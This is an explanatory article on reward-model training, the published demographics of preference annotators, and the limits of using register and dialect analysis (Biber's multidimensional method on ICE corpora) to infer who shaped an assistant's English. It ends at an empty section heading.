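# Can register and dialect analysis show whose preferences a reward model learned?

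## How annotators' choices enter a model, and what register and dialect are

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an AI system's answer and scores the answer. Developers train it on preference data, which are records of which answer somebody chose when given two or more for the same prompt, and then use its scores to shape the assistant that the public uses. Annotators are people paid to compare, rate or write answers, and a preference dataset's annotator pool is everyone whose judgments went into it. Companies seldom name these people. Corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text, has methods for telling one variety of a language from another, and researchers have begun to apply them to language models and reward models. If the annotators' habits left a trace, these methods might show who the annotators were.

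The best-known guess of this kind is the journalist Alex Hern's theory that ChatGPT overuses the word "delve" because annotators in countries like Nigeria favoured it. Willison passed it on in April 2024 in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. The theory contains three claims, each harder to establish than the last: that tuning changed the model's style, that human feedback caused the change, and that the feedback of one particular population caused it. Tracing how a single choice enters a model shows how these claims differ.

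### From a base model to an assistant

Every assistant begins as a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and an assistant respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from a Llama 3.1 base model, answered in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

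The difference comes from post-training, which is all the training after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then moves the model towards answers that somebody preferred. According to Lambert, SFT teaches the question-and-answer format and preference tuning mostly affects style. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which doesn't depend on annotators' preferences.

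OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, established the training procedure that later models followed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. For SFT, the contractors wrote example answers, producing a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded many preference pairs, from six for four answers to 36 for nine.

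### One comparison, from choice to score

Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about giving a presentation tomorrow. Lambert gives two possible replies. The warm one says that stress is a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run and some rest. The blunt one tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. An annotator picks the warm one. In some interfaces, the annotator also rates how strong the preference is (an early one at Anthropic had eight grades), but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. This leaves a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

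The Bradley-Terry formula turns many such wins and losses into scores. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of an annotator choosing answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives A an even chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds. If 73 annotators in 100 choose the warm reply, the odds are 73 to 27, and the natural logarithm of 73/27 is almost exactly 1. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability, so a single reward score means little by itself. Anyone studying how a reward model treats two dialects should therefore score both as answers to the same prompt.

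The reward model is a language model, usually the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a next word. For each record, training computes the loss −log P(chosen over rejected). The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Because the same parameters score every answer, a feature that chosen answers share across thousands of prompts, such as warmth, length or a particular word, also raises the scores of answers that no annotator saw.

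The reward model never receives the annotator's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for such information, which affects the choice but isn't available to the model. If every annotator would choose the warm reply 73% of the time, the score gap between the two replies is 1. If four-fifths of the pool would choose it 80% of the time and the remaining fifth only 45% of the time, the overall rate is still 73% and the gap is still 1. That one gap can't distinguish the two pools, so any clue to the pool's make-up has to come from the pattern of scores over many different texts.

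To test how much groups of annotators differ, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group, so most of what they had learned was common to all the groups. But all the annotators had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result is a poor guide to how much two national populations might differ.

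### From scores to a tuned model

Preference tuning then raises the probability of high-scoring answers, while a penalty holds the model near its starting point. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known exact solution to this problem:

tuned probability of A = starting probability of A × exp(r(A)/β) / Z

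Z is the sum of the same product over all possible answers to the prompt, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Writers often call the starting probability the "base" probability, though it normally comes from the SFT model and not from the raw base model. Real training only approximates the solution. (Notation varies too: Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write β where this formula has 1/β.)

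Suppose the two replies are the only ones possible, the starting model gives the warm one 20% of the time, and the warm one scores one point higher. Its share rises to 40% with β at 1, to 65% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. The annotators are the same in all three cases, and about a quarter of their choices went to the blunt reply. How often a trait appears in a tuned model is therefore a bad measure of how widely annotators preferred it, because β, an engineering setting, can turn a moderate majority of their choices into nearly all of the model's replies.

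The formula also multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a small reward advantage leaves a very rare phrase rare. If the starting model would produce a given dialect phrase once in a million answers, a one-point advantage with β at 1 raises that rate to less than three in a million. Annotators would also hardly ever see the phrase.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

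r(A) = β × log(tuned probability of A / starting probability of A) + β × log Z

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that an annotator picks A therefore depends only on how much the language model has raised or lowered each answer's probability. Engineers can then train the language model directly on the annotators' choices, with its change in probability acting as the reward. In the example with β at 1, the warm reply goes from 20% to 40.5% and the blunt one from 80% to 59.5%. The logarithms of those proportional changes are +0.70 and −0.30, which differ by the original one point of reward.

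An outsider who has a model from before and after tuning can do the same calculation for any text, but the result may reflect more than the annotators' taste. An implicit reward adds up every difference between two models, whatever produced it, and between a base model and a finished assistant that includes the effects of SFT. Christian and colleagues computed an implicit reward of this kind, with a weighting to suppress very rare words, between two models from different companies, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. When the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever in one word, the hypothetical reward that would turn Gemma into Llama ranks "Freedom" first and "Love" second to last, though no annotator ever made the choices that would turn one model into the other.

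### Writing an answer and choosing one

Annotators have done two different jobs, writing example responses and giving preferences between responses. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes asking annotators to write responses that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and separately collecting preferences for its reward models. Annotators who write examples put their own wording into the data, including their idioms, their spelling and their idea of how a polite answer opens, and the model learns to reproduce it.

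Annotators who compare answers usually write none of the wording. Both answers come from a model, usually a close relative of the one in training. Lambert explains that different models have different patterns in what they generate, and that preference data work best when they cover the patterns of the model about to be tuned. An annotator can favour "delve" only when one answer contains it and the other does not, so comparisons cannot introduce an expression that the model never produces. If a tuned model uses a phrase that its starting model almost never used, the phrase more likely came from example answers than from annotators' choices.

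Language models now do part of the work of both writing demonstrations and choosing between responses. Lambert reports that they generate most of today's SFT data. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3, for example, learned from about a million examples, most of them generated by models that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Models also supply preference data by choosing between responses, which is called AI feedback. A human judgment costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of the preference data for their latest models comes from people. All this makes it harder to identify whose preferences a model learned. A habit in Tülu 3 could come from annotators who worked for OpenAI, not the Allen Institute, and whose preferences had already shaped GPT-4o's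 prose.

### Register, dialect and style

Linguists use "variety" for any kind of language defined by who produces it or in what circumstances. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) distinguish dialect, which depends on people's social background, from register, which depends on the situation in which they use language. They also treat period as a source of variation. Dialect in this sense includes national varieties, such as Nigerian English, as well as regional and ethnic ones.

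One friend might tell another, "I've just posted your letter." An office would write, "We confirm dispatch of your letter." The register changes with the situation, whether the clerk is in Dublin, Lagos or Toronto. A speaker of Irish English might tell the same friend, "I'm after posting your letter", which has the same meaning as the first sentence and differs only in dialect. A novelist might prefer "Posted, your letter, and not a minute ago" only for its sound. This is a difference in style, which Biber and Conrad define in *Register, Genre, and Style* as a matter of aesthetic preference, associated with particular authors or periods. Machine-learning papers use "style" more loosely, for tone and formatting together. They use this looser sense in "stylistic drift", the measured change in a model's style between one training stage and the next.

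Every text has both a register and a dialect. Biber and Conrad point out that very few registers have a word or construction that appears in no other register. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and news has more nouns. A single feature is therefore weak evidence of a text's register, so Biber's method, multidimensional analysis (MDA), counts many grammatical features together and reduces them to a few dimensions of register.

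An annotator's job also favours a particular register. Guidelines that call for clear and informative answers will push annotators in Nairobi and in Ohio towards much the same kind of expository prose. Greater formality after tuning is therefore expected, and is almost no evidence of where the annotators live. A dialect feature would be better evidence, but formal writing also differs between countries. A word like "delve" may be a mark of formal register everywhere, a mark of Nigerian English, or a word that Nigerian English uses more in its formal register. To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to compare the same register across countries, and different registers within one country.

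### The steps of the inference

An argument that runs from a model's language back to a population of annotators has to establish five things.

1. The population writes in a certain way. It uses some word or construction more than other populations do in the same register. Collections of text from different countries can test this.
2. The population also prefers that way of writing in an AI's answers. People do not always reward the language they use; a teacher may speak a local dialect at home and mark it down in an essay. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.
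3. The preference reaches the data. The answers on offer have to differ in the relevant feature, a person and not a model has to do the choosing, and the choice must not turn on something else. Length and formatting are known to sway preference data.
4. The reward model learns the preference. It may have leanings of its own already: Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favoured different values even after training on identical preference data.
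5. The tuned model shows the preference. Whether it does depends on the starting probabilities, on β and on any training that comes later.

Each of the cases from 2024 to 2026 tests one or more of these steps. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show that the tuned model has a trait, and a reward model's scores for matched texts in two dialects can show which dialect it scores higher. Testing whether a population prefers its own way of writing requires annotators of known background to choose between replies that differ in that way of writing and in as little else as possible.

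## What developers have published about their annotators

Anyone who claims that a model writes like Nigerians or Filipinos needs to know who its annotators were, but for most assistants that information isn't public. The fullest public record for a commercial model is OpenAI's March 2022 description of InstructGPT's annotators. It covers only one small team that worked before ChatGPT existed, but it shows what readers can learn from such a disclosure.

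### The InstructGPT annotators

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. Ouyang and colleagues describe four selection criteria. The first two were how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and when ranking answers to the same prompt. The third was the quality of their replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. The fourth was the range of cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and a grade of about 6, then made the final selection by judgment. OpenAI therefore picked people who tended to choose as its researchers did, so some of the preferences the reward model learned may be the researchers' own.

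OpenAI later sent its annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people replied. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Nobody reported being Nigerian or Kenyan, but these figures leave out more than half the team. If two of 40 annotators had been Nigerian, and chance alone decided who replied, there would have been about a 30% chance that neither was among the 18. With four Nigerian annotators, the chance that none was included would have been about 8%. The survey therefore makes a large Nigerian share unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

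Ouyang and colleagues write that their annotators mostly come from the United States or Southeast Asia. By nationality, only seven of the 18 are American or Filipino, so the summary holds only if it counts Bangladesh, which is in South Asia. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, which may be why about ten of the 19 chose "Southeast Asian". *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that 53% of the annotators lived in Southeast Asia, but that figure is for ethnicity, not residence. Confusing the two regions matters for a study of dialect because Philippine English grew mainly out of American English and Bangladeshi English out of British. Nationality is also only a rough guide to dialect, and the published answers don't include first language.

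OpenAI's screened annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while random choices would give 50%. That is the rate expected if every annotator had about an 84% chance of picking the more popular answer in each pair. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening probably didn't cause the agreement. To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator judge most comparisons, so the training data usually doesn't show whether a choice reflects the annotator's taste or a careless click.

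The example answers that the annotators wrote for SFT were mostly very short. The median length was 18 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) when annotators had also made up the prompt, and 39 for customers' prompts. The answers total about 620,000 tokens, including some repetition, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction. Although OpenAI trained the model on this material 16 times, an answer of 18 tokens has little room for an idiom and none for the opening and closing of a letter.

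### Anthropic's annotators and two other pools

Anthropic published its own account a month later in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The company recruited most of its annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification. It had tried Mechanical Turk's international workforce and thought the quality considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. It hired other annotators through Upwork.

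Bai and colleagues chose annotators for the sophistication of their conversations with the model and didn't screen them for agreement. When they checked afterwards, annotators and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Early in the project, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. Three people who liked the same phrase could therefore account for about 12% of the choices. A linguist who found that phrase in the model might be seeing those three people's habits rather than a feature of American English.

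Anthropic surveyed both its general workforce and the "select" group that received its high-priority tasks. The results differ a good deal from OpenAI's.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, general group | Anthropic, select group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 4% |
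| Nationality published | Yes | No | No |

The 4% in the select group is one person. Ethnicity doesn't determine dialect, but speakers of African American Language (AAL) could have played only a small part in these choices. Anthropic's figures, like OpenAI's, leave out first language. Anthropic's also leave out where in the United States people grew up.

OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, relied on volunteers instead of paid annotators. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed to a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 8,576 of them machine-generated. Spanish was the second most common language after English because well-known figures in Spanish machine learning had promoted the project. The organisers announced a survey on the project's Discord channel and received 270 responses, from about 2% of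 the volunteers. Of the respondents, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. As at Anthropic, a few contributors supplied much of the data.

The OpenAssistant volunteers wrote the assistant's replies themselves and then ranked one another's, so the project's reward models learned from comparisons between human texts. These comparisons are unusually well suited to a study of dialect, because the volunteers could reward or mark down real differences in how people write. But preference tuning improved OpenAssistant's models less consistently than OpenAI's, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is partly because the reward model was trained on human writing rather than the model's own answers.

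The most useful disclosure for a dialect study concerns Sparrow, a dialogue system that DeepMind built in 2022. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) state that all their participants lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language. If annotators pass on their dialect, Sparrow should therefore have moved towards British English, which a linguist could test. A few later research datasets, such as *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), record each participant's country of birth, country of residence and proficiency in English.

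### Different jobs under one name

People who discuss ChatGPT's English often bring up Kenya because *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers labelled passages of violent, sexual and hateful text, and OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to flag such content. The labels didn't record which of two acceptable answers reads better, so they couldn't have taught ChatGPT to prefer one polite word to another.

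Toxicity labels can still filter out dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which annotators and automatic detectors were more likely to treat tweets in African American Language (AAL) as offensive. A developer who used such a detector to clean training data or block answers would make AAL rarer in the model's output, whatever the annotators who ranked answers preferred.

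Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, which Chalkidis quotes, lists three tasks for the workers the company reaches through outside platforms: choosing preferred outputs, evaluating outputs against criteria, and trying to provoke harmful outputs. Only the first yields preference data in the ordinary sense. News that a company has workers in some country, or that a platform such as Remotasks has left one, is therefore weak evidence about preferences unless we know which of these tasks the workers did.

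For part of its project, Anthropic let its Upwork annotators rewrite one of the model's answers and recorded the rewritten version as preferred to the original. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 10% of the data from that phase. Some of Meta's records for Llama 3 also rank an edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. Unlike an ordinary comparison, an edit adds the annotator's own phrasing to the preference data and marks it as the best available, so even a small share of edits could matter for a rare dialect feature.

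### What later reports leave out

Developers disclosed less about their annotators as their models became more important. Chalkidis checked the public documentation of six model families, from InstructGPT in 2022 to GPT-5 in August 2025, for answers to ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators. For GPT-4 and its successors, Chalkidis found no further information on this. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and described a detailed screening process covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing, but did not give the number of annotators or their backgrounds. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen had nothing on the subject. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data work on Gemini, but did not make clear whether that includes preference data.

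Claude is the only one of the six families whose developer has published its own preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project. Other companies have since trained on them, including Meta, which started its Llama 2 reward models on public datasets while it gathered its own data. Those datasets included Anthropic's comparisons, earlier OpenAI data and material from Stack Exchange. Anthropic had first trained its reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' own votes as the signal. Even a complete list of the annotators Meta hired for Llama 2 would therefore omit Anthropic's American annotators and an unknown number of people who upvoted posts online.

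Commercial secrecy is only part of the problem. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 academic papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over the period, but papers, especially those evaluating models, still often left out annotators' language proficiency and social background.

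Researchers who want to test a theory about annotators have to guess who the annotators were. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, complain that undisclosed procedures and datasets make the effects of human feedback hard to study. For an experiment on word choice, they recruited people from the Global South to stand in for annotators, because technology companies often hire there, and 90% of their participants came from Africa. In the InstructGPT survey, 13 of the 18 nationalities belong to the Global South as usually defined, but only one is African. The survey therefore supports recruiting from the Global South better than it supports a mostly African sample. Later annotator pools may have been quite different, but the documentation doesn't show whether they were.

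### The developer's instructions

Annotators follow instructions when they choose between responses, so even a complete record of the annotators would not explain a model's style. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows their own preferences as well as their annotators', because they wrote the guidelines and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

In their published instructions, developers ask for a recognisable register. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told annotators to value clear language and to avoid long or rambling answers. In borderline cases, it told them to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. Its training instructions differed in at least one way, putting helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide what "helpful" meant, but in its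 longer instructions it still told them that the AI should always be polite, friendly and suitably humble, and should avoid needless chatter. OpenAssistant asked its volunteers for polite, concise and friendly replies, and Kilcher and colleagues observed that the trained models followed the guidelines closely.

InstructGPT's hedging shows how the effect of an instruction to annotators could be mistaken for a cultural trait. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know and offered several outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. A linguist who counted words like "might" and "possible" could easily attribute the habit to Filipino or Bangladeshi politeness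 instead, since both explanations predict the same text. The researchers didn't test their suspicion, which would have required collecting the annotators' choices again without that instruction.

Guidelines explain broad traits such as hedging, courtesy and brevity well, but they explain less about a preference for one word over its synonym or for a point of dialect grammar, because the published excerpts don't go into such detail. Developers can also intervene after the annotators have finished. Meta removed Llama 3 training examples that contained many emojis or were overly apologetic. Chalkidis couldn't establish whether Meta removed them from the preference data or only from the SFT data, but in either case the missing apologies reflect Meta's decision rather than the annotators' habits.

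### Machines in the annotators' place

Some of the text and choices that developers attribute to people may come from AI. Kilcher and colleagues tried to keep copied replies out of OpenAssistant, but they acknowledge that some contributors may have used automated means to enter data. The organisers of PRISM told participants not to submit answers written by a language model. A contributor who pastes in a chatbot's reply adds the chatbot's style to the dataset under a human name, and anyone relying on a demographic survey would attribute that style to the contributor's country.

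Chatbot use is harder to detect when annotators choose between answers than when they write them. If an annotator asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks accordingly, the recorded choice looks the same as a human judgment. The way annotators are paid can encourage such shortcuts. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers by the task, and Bai and colleagues note that this rewarded quicker conversations. The problem is smaller in the 2022 records than in later ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic collected those choices before ChatGPT made a chatbot easily available to every annotator.

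Developers have also openly replaced annotators with AI feedback. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method in which a model uses written principles to produce the training signal for harmlessness. Anthropic later said, in a passage Chalkidis quotes, that the method gives the model explicit values instead of values determined implicitly by human feedback. In 2023 OpenAI added machine-generated comparisons to the reward data for GPT-4 to discourage invented details in tasks such as summarising a supplied text. In 2024 Meta wrote of Llama 3 that "most of our training data is model-generated".

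As developers use more AI feedback, any dialect among the human annotators will be harder to detect in the reward model. The judging model may also add preferences from its own pretraining or from its developer's principles, and a survey of the people a company employs today would not reveal either source.

### From crowd workers to specialists

The remaining human work has shifted towards people with professional knowledge. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 of its annotators, mostly generalists. The company said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold, in fields including science, finance and medicine.

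Dialect analysis is harder to apply to specialists than to the annotator pools of 2022, because doctors and accountants learn to write in a professional register that varies less between countries than everyday speech does. Knowing where the specialists live would help, but the companies' own documents don't include this information. In its May 2025 documentation for Claude 4, Anthropic again mentions the platforms that engage its data workers, but Chalkidis found nothing there about who those workers are.

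## Multidimensional analysis and how well it separates known varieties of English

Because so little has been published about annotators, researchers have to work from the model's language, and a common tool for describing it is Biber's multidimensional analysis (MDA). Biber published the method in 1988 to compare speech with writing. It scores each text for how conversational it is, how narrative, and so on. These scores describe the situations in which language is used, but they may not also show which population a writer belongs to. Linguists have tested this several times by scoring texts from the International Corpus of English (ICE), a set of similarly designed text collections from different countries, and have found that national origin explains little of the variation.

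### From grammatical counts to a dimension score

The University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* says Biber used one existing collection of writing and one of speech, and added personal and professional letters. *Multidimensional analysis and the study of world Englishes* (Xiao, 2009) puts the total at 481 British English texts, or about 960,000 words. The analysis has five steps.

1. A program tags 67 grammatical features in every text, among them past-tense verbs, contractions, passives and second-person pronouns.
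2. The program counts each feature per 1,000 words, which makes long and short texts comparable.
3. The researcher standardizes each count by subtracting the feature's average across all the texts and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the texts vary. Otherwise nouns, which run to hundreds per 1,000 words, would swamp contractions, which average about 13 in Xiao's data.
4. Factor analysis, a statistical procedure, finds groups of features that rise and fall together. Stories tend to have many past-tense verbs and many third-person pronouns, for example, while legal contracts have few of either. Each group forms a factor, and each feature has a loading on it, a number that shows how closely the feature follows the factor and in which direction.
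5. For each factor, the researcher adds up the standardized counts of the features with high positive loadings and subtracts those of the features with high negative ones. CMU TextStat's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package* gives 0.35 as the conventional cut-off for a high loading. Xiao used 0.30.

The researcher then names each factor as a dimension, based on the features and registers at each end. Biber extracted seven factors, but only one feature loaded strongly on the last. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) lists the other six, given here in plainer terms.

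| Dimension | A high score means | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, interactive language | Language packed with information |
| 2 | Storytelling | Little or no storytelling |
| 3 | References that depend on the situation, such as "here" | References that the text spells out |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral explanation |
| 5 | Abstract content | Concrete content |
| 6 | Detail added while speaking | Detail worked into the sentence in advance |

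Two invented pieces of travel advice show how a score is calculated. One begins, "You don't need a visa, but I'd check before you book. They've changed the rules twice." The other begins, "Confirmation of entry requirements in advance of the reservation of flights is advisable, in view of recent amendments to the regulations." If each continued in the same style for 1,000 words, the counts might be those below, which are also invented. The averages and standard deviations are Xiao's published figures for a factor much like Biber's Dimension 1. Nominalisations are nouns with endings such as -tion and -ment.

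| Feature | Average (standard deviation) | First text: count | First text: standardized | Second text: count | Second text: standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 12.9 (14.6) | 35 | +1.5 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Second-person pronouns | 12.5 (13.5) | 30 | +1.3 | 4 | −0.6 |
| Nominalisations | 21.5 (15.2) | 8 | −0.9 | 50 | +1.9 |
| Prepositions | 92.2 (25.8) | 70 | −0.9 | 125 | +1.3 |

Contractions and second-person pronouns have positive loadings, and nominalisations and prepositions have negative ones, so the first text scores 1.5 + 1.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 4.6 and the second scores −0.9 − 0.6 − 1.9 − 1.3 = −4.7. Xiao's full factor has about 50 features, but the arithmetic is the same. The loadings determine only which features enter the sum and with which sign, and every included feature has equal weight.

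The second text could come from a government office in any English-speaking country, or it could be a friendly note from somebody who learned at school that good advice should sound official. Its score of −4.7 doesn't distinguish between the two.

Scores for short texts are erratic. In a 50-word answer, a single contraction is a rate of 20 per 1,000 words, which raises the score by 1.4 points over an answer with none. For this reason, *How stable are multivariate findings about register variation across varieties of English?* (Frenken, Evert and colleagues, 2025) excludes every text with fewer than 100 words or ten sentences. By that standard, most of the example answers that InstructGPT's annotators wrote would be far too short to score individually.

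Scores can vary even within a long text. When Milička and colleagues split British texts from a recent corpus into two parts, the second part scored on average 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than the first, which means it was closer to informational prose. A researcher who sees a model's score fall by that much therefore can't assume that anything about its "author" has changed.

### What the ICE corpora contain

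The International Corpus of English (ICE) began in 1990, and 26 research teams joined it to collect the English of their own countries or regions. *Design of ICE Corpora* gives every team the same plan, with 500 texts of about 2,000 words each, 300 of them spoken. The written part includes letters, student essays, news reports, academic prose, instructions, editorials and fiction. Because each collection has the same mix of registers, researchers can compare Indian letters with British letters, which they couldn't do with text scraped from the web.

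Each country's million words include only about 60,000 words of letters, 40,000 of instructional writing and 20,000 of editorials. These samples are large enough for studying pronouns or passives but far too small for studying a rare word such as "delve". A word that a population uses ten times per million words would appear, on average, less than once in that country's letters.

The texts are also old. VARIENG's *International Corpus of English* dates the British ones to 1990–1992. Most of the annotators who answered OpenAI's InstructGPT survey were under 35, so they were small children or not yet born when the texts were produced. One advantage of the texts' age is that no chatbot helped write them. But the corpus has no category for online chat, and none for answers to strangers' questions, which are most of what an assistant writes.

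African varieties are also poorly covered. VARIENG's *International Corpus of English (ICE)*, a provisional catalogue entry, lists an East African corpus and only the written part of a Nigerian one. Xiao compared Great Britain, Hong Kong, India, the Philippines and Singapore, and Frenken and colleagues added Canada, Ireland, Jamaica and New Zealand. Neither study included an African corpus, so neither directly tests the idea that a model writes like Nigerians or Kenyans.

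### How much goes with register and how much with country

Xiao applied an enlarged version of MDA to 2,500 ICE texts, 500 from each of the five countries. The study began with 141 features, adding categories of meaning to Biber's grammatical ones, and ended with 109 features on nine factors. Xiao ran the factor analysis on all five countries' texts together, so national differences could shape the factors, which was not possible in Biber's original study because all its texts were British.

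Xiao tested whether scores on each factor differed between the 12 registers and between the five varieties. The F value from this test compares the differences between groups with the differences among texts in the same group, and would be about 1 if the groups differed only by chance. On Factor 1, which runs from casual, interactive language to elaborate, informative language, F was 859 for register and 19 for variety. Both results are statistically significant, but with 2,500 texts, a difference can be significant and still be much too small to show where a given text came from.

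Xiao doesn't publish the share of variation associated with variety of English, but the F values and the number of texts are enough to estimate it. The table gives the estimates for three factors. The third column of figures, the interaction, covers national differences that appear in only some registers.

| Factor | Register | Variety | Interaction | Other differences between texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
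| 1: interactive or informative | 78% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 20% |
| 5: future projection | 11% | 6% | 6% | 77% |
| 9: reported speech | 26% | 0.6% | 5% | 69% |

On seven of the nine factors, variety's own share is below 1.5%. Factor 5, which combines infinitives, conditional clauses and verbs such as "will", "can" and "must", is the most notable exception. British texts score highest on it in all the printed registers, and Indian texts score lowest in nearly every register. Xiao quotes an earlier suggestion that Indians may think less about the future, but counts of "will" can't support a claim about how people think. Xiao accepts that corpus studies describe differences better than they explain them.

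Nationality is easier to detect when the texts compared share a register. The writer's country then accounts for about 8% of the differences on Factor 1 and 14% on Factor 5, though chance alone would produce about two percentage points of each. On Factor 1, this means the national averages are only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the register's average, so scores from different countries overlap heavily. A researcher could perhaps tell that a thousand letters came from India rather than Britain, but could infer very little about the origin of ten letters.

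Axel Bohmann, a linguist at Freiburg, reached a similar result with ten ICE corpora and a different set of features. The introduction to his book *Variation in English Worldwide*, which also draws on Twitter messages, refers to the "relative predictive weakness of variety compared to register". His related study, *ICE corpora, register, and omitted variable bias*, finds that a text's ICE category predicts its language better than its country does, usually by a factor of at least ten.

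Bohmann also shows that researchers can easily mistake differences in register for differences between national varieties. In a case study of verb complementation (the choice between patterns such as "start to write" and "start writing"), apparent differences between varieties became less significant once the statistical model included register. Anyone who compares a chatbot's explanations with a country's newspapers could make the same mistake, because the two differ in register and some of that difference will look like dialect.

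Frenken and colleagues tested whether such findings hold for a different set of countries. They repeated an earlier study of Hong Kong, Jamaica and New Zealand, using 41 features, and then extended it to nine countries and 7,930 texts. They confirmed the main result that register differences were much stronger than differences between varieties. In the earlier study, a classifier given only four dimensions had assigned 60% of texts to the correct one of 20 ICE categories.

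One of the earlier study's conclusions about countries needed revising. Speech in Jamaica and Hong Kong had seemed unusually varied on the dimension from conversational to written style, with New Zealand as the implied norm. But the six additional countries resembled Jamaica and Hong Kong, so New Zealand was the unusual one. A study that compares a language model with only two or three national corpora could likewise mistake a common trait for one distinctive of a single country.

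This study's method somewhat favors register differences over national ones. Frenken and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of features that best separate groups the researcher specifies, and they specified the ICE registers. Specifying countries instead would produce dimensions that separate countries better. But they also tried a method that uses no labels on the three-country data, and national differences did not stand out there either.

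### Why the dimensions lose sight of dialect

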